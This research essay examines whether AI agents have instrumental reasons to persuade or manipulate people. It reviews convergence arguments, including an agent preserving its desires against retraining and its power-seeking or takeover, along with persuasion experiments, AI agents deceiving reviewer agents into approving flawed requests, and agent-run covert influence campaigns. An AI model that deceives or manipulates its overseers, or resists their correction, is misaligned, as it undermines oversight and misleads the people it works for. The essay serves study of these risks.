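Critics of instrumental convergence have focused on the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time more and might fail anyway. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also distinguishes what would raise an agent's chance of success from what the agent would actually pursue. Carlsmith's 2021 report, from the other side of the debate, makes the compatible point that whether people pursue the same reward depends on the effort it takes. Most people won't devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

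Gallow asks what one could predict about an imaginary rational agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires, so that no outcome starts with an advantage and how much she wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants the others. He then proves that in any one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If the options are to write to the manager or not to write, her rationality alone doesn't favour either.

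Some biases do appear when Sia has more options or has to choose in several stages. She is somewhat more likely to pick acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions she is also more likely to preserve her current desires and to keep further choices open. A simple game illustrates the bias towards keeping choices open. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes and her liking for each is an independent draw from the same distribution. The first prize then has a 20% chance of being her favourite, so there is an 80% chance that she waits on the first day.

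These biases give mixed support to persuasion. A manager's goodwill may keep options open for later. But persuasion depends on someone else's judgment, so it will often leave more to chance than rewriting code. Preserving her desires gives Sia a reason to influence people only if they might change those desires, for example by retraining her. The biases can also be very small. Gallow says that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but are still unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

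In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that no such widely useful goal can be used to rank all the options an agent might face. For example, an agent might be able to win the trust of either the finance director or the head of security. Whose trust gives it more power depends on whether it needs money or access, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't tell whom it will approach.

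Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Carlsmith reaches a similar view in a later essay. If an AI system could take over the world easily and in many ways, it would hardly need to worry about failure, and it could probably find a route that avoided anything it disliked doing. The general argument is therefore strongest for agents that may have little need to persuade anyone, unless persuasion is one of their routes to takeover.

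For weaker agents, which depend more on people, the details of each choice matter. Carlsmith compares an agent's best rogue option with its best alternative, using four quantities. Ambition (*A*) is how much the agent values what it would gain. Inhibition (*I*) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain it. Failure aversion (*F*) is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and satisfaction (*S*) is how good it finds the best alternative. Carlsmith gives no formula, but one simple way to combine them is to say that the agent goes ahead if

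$$p\,(A - I) - (1-p)\,F > S$$

where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success. In Carlsmith's example, an employee could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, but would then have to live in hiding. Suppose, with invented values, that *A* is 10, *I* is 3, *F* is 8 and *S* is 2. At the even odds that Carlsmith gives her, the left side comes to minus 0.5, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above two in three.

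Honest persuasion does well in this comparison. Asking the manager openly for a larger budget breaks no rule, and the agent loses very little if the manager refuses. Honest persuasion may not even be a rogue option, in which case it belongs among the alternatives, where it raises the value of *S* and makes manipulation harder to justify. A later section compares both kinds of persuasion more fully with an agent's other options.

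There is also reason not to rely too heavily on the proofs, whichever side they favour, because developers don't draw an agent's desires at random. Gallow grants that training a system for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task, and he sets this aside only for the sake of argument. An agent trained on office work, where asking people for things is routine, may be much more inclined to ask than Sia.

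### Values, habits and roles

Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. An agent's values might rule out a useful means in the same way. To show that language models understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

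This is weak evidence about what an agent would do, since the question had an obvious right answer and nothing was at stake. Carlsmith had already argued in 2021 that capable systems will probably understand what people want, and that the hard part is getting them to pursue it. Thorstad's case is also stronger against catastrophe than against persuasion. He stresses that most people seek some money and power, while very few seek control over humanity. An agent with only slightly lax values might send a misleading email, even if it lacked the monstrous values needed to give everyone tumours.

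Training might instead give agents habits of thought that keep them from considering certain plans. People rarely consider murder as a way to get what they want, perhaps because they have learned not to. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to plan well about everything else while consistently overlooking something useful. For persuasion the habit would have to be even more selective, because an office agent writes to people all day and can't do its job without influencing them. Similarly, Carlsmith says an AI that runs a company can't be averse to all power-seeking, only to the unintended kinds.

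More basically, plans may not drive the behaviour of these systems at all. Carlsmith notes that a language model may be capable of planning without its output coming from a plan. It might instead act from a trained habit or a role. A model playing a considerate assistant might do whatever such assistants usually do, and one playing a pushy salesman might press for a sale even when nothing depended on it. The five premises would then predict much less, because they describe a calculation that the system wouldn't be making.

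They would still somewhat affect its behaviour, because training can favour habits that happen to work, and roles such as fundraiser or negotiator involve persuasion. Developers also want agents that can complete long tasks in a changing world, which is difficult for a system that ignores the consequences of its actions. A later section covers how agents have behaved when nobody told them to manipulate people.

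Valuing honesty for its own sake would be the clearest obstacle to an agent manipulating people. In Carlsmith's terms, such an agent would have a high inhibition about lying, even when a lie would work well. An agent that is honest only because honesty serves its other goals is less dependable. Bostrom warns that this kind of good behaviour can end abruptly when something else would serve those goals better.

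Wanting to influence people can also give an agent a reason to become honest. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss good deals if potential partners can't trust it to keep its commitments. It might therefore adopt keeping them as a final goal, and let others verify that it has this goal.

Even sincere honesty doesn't rule out every way of influencing people. An agent that dislikes one route to a goal may find a similar route that it doesn't dislike, so a rule against false statements may lead it to mislead people with carefully chosen true ones. Carlsmith also expects a prohibition on lying to face the same problems as other objectives that developers try to instil. Training may reward something that only resembles honesty, or produce a system that behaves honestly for some other reason. Any version of honesty would also still allow the data-processing agent to tell its manager, correctly,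 that the jobs are waiting too long.

### A bug tonight and a charity over ten years

The argument's premises apply very differently to an agent that has to fix a software bug by tonight and to one that has to maximise a charity's income over ten years.

| Premise | Bug by tonight | Charity over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The goal reaches beyond the exchange | Yes, but only by hours | Yes |
| People control something useful | Sometimes, such as access to a system | Yes, since donors control most of the income |
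| Messages can change what they do | Probably, for a simple request | Yes for some donors, but how many is uncertain |
| Influence beats the other options | Rarely, since editing the code is usually better | Usually, since most other routes also involve persuading someone |
| Nothing rules it out | True of an honest request, and of a lie only if the agent's values permit it | True of honest appeals, and of false ones only if the agent's values permit them |

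The agent with the bug will normally just edit the code. But if it needs a log file that only the engineer on duty can open, it has a good reason to ask for it. It can probably get the file by truthfully explaining that the bug is urgent and the log would help. This is persuasion in the broad sense, but it is hardly a persuasion project.

If the engineer hesitates, the agent could claim that customers are losing data. An agent that cares only about tonight has no reason to run a long campaign, but it also has one less reason to be honest, because it loses nothing if the engineer discovers the lie tomorrow. Whether it lies depends mostly on its values and on the chance that the engineer checks the claim immediately.

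The charity's agent would rely mostly on persuasion. It could invest the reserves or sell goods, but donations come from people who decide to give. The agent might persuade them honestly or deceive them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest appeals raise 100 a year, or 1,000 over the ten years. False stories about beneficiaries raise 130 a year until a journalist exposes them, and 50 a year after that. If the exposure comes after three years, the total is 740. The false stories raise more than honest appeals only if they stay secret for more than about six years. The long horizon gives the agent more reason to influence donors, but also more to lose from deceiving them.

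The argument therefore gives agents a conditional reason to influence people, and honest persuasion will often be enough. It usually takes little effort, still works if people find out about it, and is available to an agent that refuses to lie. Manipulation adds the most when the truth wouldn't persuade people, for instance when an agent wants a larger budget for data-processing jobs that don't justify one.

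## How persuasive AI systems are in experiments

The argument for influencing people assumes that an agent's messages can change what people do. Researchers have now tested this on more than 100,000 people. In nearly all of these experiments, they told the AI to persuade, so the results show how well AI systems can persuade, not how likely they are to try unprompted. Much of the evidence comes from overlapping teams led by Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, so the largest studies are not fully independent.

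### How researchers measure persuasion

A typical experiment asks participants how far they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to talk with an AI that argues for the statement or to join a control group, which talks about something else or has no conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should differ on average only in the conversation they had.

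Suppose both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group at 52. The persuaded group rose 12 points, but the control group rose 2 points without any persuasion, so the effect is 10 points.

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. For an agent that needs a manager's approval, the average matters less than whether that manager moves far enough to say yes.

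Participants can also report a new opinion without giving anything up, so some experiments measure behaviour, such as signing a petition or donating money. In some experiments, researchers contact participants again weeks or months later. Many teams preregister their experiments by publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

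### Rough parity in the early studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The pooled difference in persuasiveness was about 2% of the standard deviation of individual scores (Hedges' *g* = 0.02), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

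That average covers very different results, and the researchers estimate that chance doesn't explain about three quarters of the variation between them. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and many of the models were old even then. Five of the twelve comparisons used models from the GPT-3 family, and in seven, people read a single text instead of holding a conversation. The type of model, the format and the topic together explained most of the differences between studies. But none was statistically significant alone, and twelve results are very few for separating the effects of three factors.

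In one of the newer studies in the pool, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader steered them towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had incentives to succeed, making people more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. But Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions with the same people, while the humans did not. An agent that writes to the same manager every week might also become less persuasive over time.

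The meta-analysis therefore fairly summarizes results for models up to early 2025, many of which wrote single messages, but it is a poor guide to how persuasive newer models are in conversation.

### The December 2025 experiments

Two large studies came out on the same day in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), about 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average.

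Conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the best model, prompt and training would raise these figures to 15.9 and 26.5 points. The study had no human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether a person would have done as well in the same nine minutes.

The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), reports four experiments about real votes: the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that after three to five rounds of conversation, voters had moved towards the candidate they liked less. The shifts were much larger than those usually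 found in studies of political advertising. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that the findings go against the common view that political opinions are extremely hard to change.

The voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so knowing about an attempt to persuade doesn't make people immune to it. But these voters had agreed to listen, and the effects may not appear outside experiments.

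### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to influence. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. In the first three experiments, people talked by text about one of ten British policy issues, without being told whether their partner was human. In the control condition, they chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

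Four kinds of people competed with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers who matched the UK population | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
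| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. The debaters were less persuasive than the AI even though they had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. They could also win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

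A few people could be much more persuasive than the average, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The most persuasive was a debater, whose effect of 9.9 points was 4 points below the AI's.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. First they coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

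The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. It had been writing about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

The restricted AI was still as persuasive as debaters who had about six weeks' notice, two rounds of preparation and hours of coaching, so this result is less reassuring for people than it may seem. An agent writing to a manager who only reads short emails would lose its advantage, but it could still argue about as well as an expert. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

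Some features of the set-up probably favoured the AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the humans couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. All the persuaders were strangers to their audience. The researchers note that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, who in an office would include most of the manager's colleagues.

### From opinions to money

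The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation, each of 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2026, gave the ratio as "nearly 3x". The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

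Linch objects that the paper overstates this finding, since donations of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real giving. AppcoUK's own record supports the objection. Its real campaigns raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, and those donors faced a different decision from someone giving up part of a small bonus they have just received. The experiment does show that the AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but it doesn't show that a charity would triple its income by replacing its canvassers with AI.

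AI also influenced behaviour in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, who could sign real petitions and give money to charity (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). Conversations with an AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points.

The same work, as described in the study of experts, found that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour can be unrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions best are less effective at producing political action. This is a reason for caution about every result on opinions. An agent might convince its manager that the jobs are waiting too long and still not get the budget.

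### How much remains later

Most of the effect fades. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the *Nature* experiments, about a third remained after a little longer. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked with experts or AI about policy, and 2,782 of them responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had been in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

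These figures come from different models and topics, so they don't form a single trend. Some effects may also last longer than others. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months.

How much the fading matters depends on how long the agent needs the effect to last. If the manager approves the budget at the end of the conversation, the agent doesn't need the manager to stay persuaded. An agent that wants a voter's support in ten months would keep about a seventh of the effect unless it talked to the voter again. Whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect is unknown, and the quiz experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would.

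### Where the persuasive power comes from

The *Science* experiments also varied how the AI argued and how it had been trained, so the sources of its effect can be compared. The baselines below come from the accepted version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper. They differ because the comparisons used different models and participants.

| Change | Effect before, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
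| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of one that only asks for persuasion | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (a projection) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

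**Quantity of information.** The researchers gave the models eight different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Presenting a lot of facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

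The later study of experts found the same pattern in people. Differences in the number of claims accounted for about 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why claims persuade people. Each claim may persuade the listener a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

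In the study of experts, the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce its lead. This counts against another explanation, which Schoenegger and colleagues had suggested, that AI persuades because it expresses more conviction than people do.

Still, the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Skilled people seem to persuade more with each claim, while an AI at full speed persuades more overall by making many more claims, about 37.

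**Accuracy.** Persuasive models also made more false claims. Overall, 81% of claims in the *Science* experiments were more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Models in the *Nature* study also made inaccurate claims, to varying degrees, despite explicit instructions to stay truthful.

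The evidence mostly suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand likewise told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth.

This suggests that honest agents could be just as persuasive as dishonest ones wherever there are enough true things to say, which is fairly encouraging. It is less encouraging that, in the study of experts, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong. If making more claims is more persuasive, and listeners can't tell which are true, an agent with a weak case can make up for it by inventing facts. The data-processing agent whose jobs don't justify a larger budget is in this position, although a manager with access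 to the logs could check its claims more easily than a stranger in a survey could.

**Conversation.** A dialogue with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points and a written message from it by about 6, and GPT-4.5 showed a similar gap. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages about controversial issues in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. That result doesn't rule out a gain that the experiment was unable to detect, and the very large British sample suggests that conversation probably does add to persuasion. To get that gain, an agent needs someone who will write back for several minutes.

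**Personalisation.** Tailoring a message to its reader can only help if people respond differently to the same message. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that other researchers have disputed this assumption. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, including adding participants' explanations of their views to the prompt and training on their age, gender and politics. None added as much as 1 point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit either. But any AI in a conversation already adapts to what the other person writes, so these experiments measured only what a profile adds to that. They didn't test the kind of knowledge an office agent might gather from a year of someone's emails.

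**Training for persuasion.** The more successful method used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o as OpenAI released it in August 2024. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

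Ordinary product development can have a larger effect than either. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though researchers believe the two were the same size. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training for outsiders to identify the cause. A developer may therefore make a model more persuasive without intending to.

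**Model size.** For single messages, the gains in persuasiveness from using larger models shrink quickly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, showed 25,982 people messages from 24 models on ten U.S. political issues. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mostly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and a model that already does both has little to gain from getting better at them.

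In conversations the gain is steadier but still logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of points. Under the 2025 projection, ten times more computing power would raise a leading model from 10.6 points to about 12.2, and a hundred times more would raise it to about 13.8. Even this gain is uncertain for commercial models, where the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion, perhaps because companies train them so differently.

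An AI's persuasive power also depends on what people think of it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less when they had reason to think it politically biased. According to the study of experts, a label that only identifies a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive. So people may discount a message more when its source seems biased than when they only know it came from an AI, which gives an agent with a stake in the outcome a reason to appear neutral.

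### When the target is another AI agent

The manager who reviews the data-processing agent's request may itself be an AI. Smith and colleagues tested this situation in three settings. In each, one agent asked another to approve something the reviewer had grounds to reject: a proposal that conflicted with a data-protection policy, computer code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered plan. Each agent could send up to four messages.

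The instruction to persuade raised approvals by about 19 percentage points and the instruction to coerce by about 6, compared with 31 for deception. Extra chances to win approval may have inflated these figures too. The reviewers never gave a threat as their reason for approving.

Deception helped much more here than fabrication did in the political conversations, probably because these reviewers were checking a request against a rule, so one false statement about the facts could remove the objection. An opinion about immigration or taxes seldom depends on a single fact. Budget requests and access permissions look more like the rule-checking case, so the results on political persuasion may be a poor guide to how well lying would work on the people or AIs reviewing them.

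Smith and colleagues also tested agents of equal standing. When two agents negotiated a meeting time, deception improved the deceiver's result by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that used persuasion or coercion gained little overall because more negotiations ended without a deal. In another setting, two research agents shared a forum, and one had instructions to draw the other into unproductive work. Persuasion made the other agent about 21 percentage points more likely to change direction.

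*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined what an agent claims to believe rather than what it approves. The researchers had two copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, talk to each other. One copy, the target, played a person with traits taken from one of 3,309 respondents to an American social survey. The other tried to make the target's views more extreme over 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war.

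The influencer either worked on an existing belief that mattered to the target or promoted one that didn't matter to it. Both approaches made the target's answers more extreme than a neutral conversation on the same subject did, and the first had the larger effect on every measure. The change also spread to related beliefs, while an unrelated one stayed fairly stable. This makes it less likely that the target was simply answering every question with a higher number as the conversation went on.

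The comparison between the two approaches is weaker. Important beliefs concerned things like work, retirement and money troubles, while the unimportant ones came from a list that included whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. People, real or simulated, would presumably be less willing to fight a war over a belief like that. A role-playing model also faces no consequences for its answer about going to war. The experiment shows that one small model can change what another copy of itself says in character, but Smith and colleagues' reviewers are better evidence about agents whose decisions have consequences.

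## What AI-run influence campaigns have achieved

The people in the persuasion experiments had signed up to talk, usually for money, but a campaign must first reach people, get their attention and win enough trust that they listen. It must then change what they believe and get them to act on it, and the effect must last long enough to matter.

A campaign loses people at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to text 100,000 voters. Of the five rates below, three are real but come from different sources, and two are invented. A congressional campaign reported the reply rate. The share who switch comes from the US experiment in *Nature*, where about 1 in 25 participants moved to supporting the chatbot's candidate (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*). The share who stay persuaded comes from the follow-up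 to the *Nature* experiments. That step comes before the action because the new belief has to last until polling day to affect a vote.

| Step | Rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and attention: the voter replies | 1.7% | 1,700 |
| Trust: the voter stays for a proper conversation | 1 in 2 (invented) | 850 |
| Changed belief: the voter switches candidate | 1 in 25 | 34 |
| Lasting effect: the switch survives until polling day | 1 in 3 | about 11 |
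| Changed action: the voter turns out | 7 in 10 (invented) | about 8 |

If all 100,000 people had listened as participants in an experiment do, the same chatbot would have gained the campaign about 930 votes instead of eight. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the gain from eight votes to sixteen.

Each AI conversation costs very little, but a campaign that sends more texts still has to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with the price of reaching people included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than one might expect when the conversations themselves are almost free.

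### Chatbots that text voters

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used a chatbot to text people during the 2026 US midterm elections. His team sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot, which is 1.7% of the number of texts sent.

Other campaigns had similar results. A group called Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided in a Wisconsin court race, and that over 10,000 (roughly 0.9%) responded. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that over 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations (about 1.2%).

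Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, gives a higher response rate of 5–10% in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Both figures could be right if many responses are too short to count as conversations, or if the firm texts the same person several times. About 1% looks like the better estimate of the share of recipients a chatbot gets to argue with.

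Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses the Parsi figure to argue that AI persuasion has failed outside the laboratory. He writes that one campaign had a 1.7% response rate and that only 10–20% of those who responded stayed for an hour or more. But no campaign reported both numbers. The 1.7% is Parsi's, and the 10–20% is Santalucia's claim about people who reply to chatbots, so multiplying them would give a rate that nobody has measured.

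The second number is also shaky, because Santalucia told KERA News that 10–20% of people who respond exchange ten or more texts, which could easily take an hour if the voter pauses between replies. Even with pauses, an hour is a long time to keep answering a political chatbot, since the median conversation in the US experiment took about six minutes. Santalucia described one woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. He sells the service, so he has reason to pick a striking case. But it fits a pattern in which nearly everyone ignores the chatbot and a few people give it far more attention than they would give an advertisement.

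Voice calls seem to have done worse. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate in Ohio, tried an AI system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. He said in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice describe itself as an AI volunteer.

Campaigns can get information about voters from these conversations, as well as votes. Convos, which supplies texting chatbots, scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100 and passes the score to the campaign. Parsi phoned people the system had rated as strongly opposed to him. A count of replies would miss the AI's part in this, which was to find people for Parsi to persuade.

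### AI-made advertising and the election result

Advertising involved far more money. Tadepalli, citing figures from Wesleyan University, reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. He says the campaigns themselves acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. He argues that if AI messages had changed minds, Republicans should have gained late in the race and beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

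This rules out a large, late gain for Republicans from AI, unless something else hurt them even more, but a modest gain is still possible. If AI advertising improved the Republicans' margin by one point while everything else in the campaign's final weeks reduced it by five, the polls would have missed by the four points that Tadepalli reports. If the ads worked earlier in the year, the polls would already have included their effect.

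In the experiments, AI had its largest effects in conversation, where it could answer objections and present many facts over nine minutes. An AI-generated ad can't do either, so the $187 million is mostly evidence about a cheaper way to make conventional ads.

### Covert operations and the Breakout Scale

Tadepalli points to the reports that OpenAI has published since 2024 on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations. Although they didn't have to identify themselves or stick to the truth, none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because hardly anyone else was replying.

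Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 to rank operations by how far their material travels. A category 1 operation stays on one platform and in one community. A category 2 operation either appears on several platforms or spreads to new communities on one, and a category 3 operation does both. In category 4, mainstream media have picked up the story, and in category 5, celebrities have repeated it. An operation reaches category 6 if it provokes a policy response, another concrete action, or a call for violence.

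The scale measures spread, which is easier to observe than persuasion. A hoax might reach category 6 because officials overreacted to it, even if few voters believed it, while an operation that quietly won over a dozen legislators by email might stay in category 1. A low score is therefore good evidence that a mass campaign failed, but little evidence of whether an attempt to influence a few chosen people worked.

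The first OpenAI report is also old. In August 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had seen AI-powered tactics bring influence campaigns only "incremental" gains in productivity and content, according to *Meta fends off AI-aided deception as US election nears* (Chapman, 2024). Two years later, every covert network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form.

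But heavy use of AI didn't reliably bring an audience, as four of those networks show.

| Origin of the network | Use of AI | Accounts following it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, posing as a think tank | Invented analysts with AI-generated photos, videos and biographies | About 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, posing as local news | Articles written by language models | About 500 on Instagram |
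| Iran, posing as Americans | Some of the posts | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| Israel, working for paying clients | Automated comments, produced in bulk | About 32,500 on Facebook, 248,000 on Instagram |

The Russian network had some of the most elaborate personas Meta described and spent about $6,400 on ads, yet its audience was only the size of a village. The Israeli network spent about $100. Its operators used a method they called "Mother-Child", in which clusters of automated accounts left relevant comments on the main accounts' posts to make them look busy and extend their reach. The AI was thus used partly to influence the platforms' ranking systems, which decide what people see. Some of the 248,000 followers may also have been fake, since Meta counts accounts, not people.

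### Campaigns that agents ran

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had gone further and let AI agents run the accounts. According to Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), the groups deployed hundreds of agents built on freely available Chinese models. The agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted about politics, and coordinated messages across the accounts. US officials and researchers called these some of the first known cases in which agents built on Chinese models ran nearly the whole campaign. They traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups, and the Israeli ones to two private companies.

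Anews called the campaigns "relatively crude", and their novelty is not evidence of how much effect they had. The Iranian accounts, which nearly 80,000 people followed, posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, shared memes critical of Republicans and tagged journalists and politicians.

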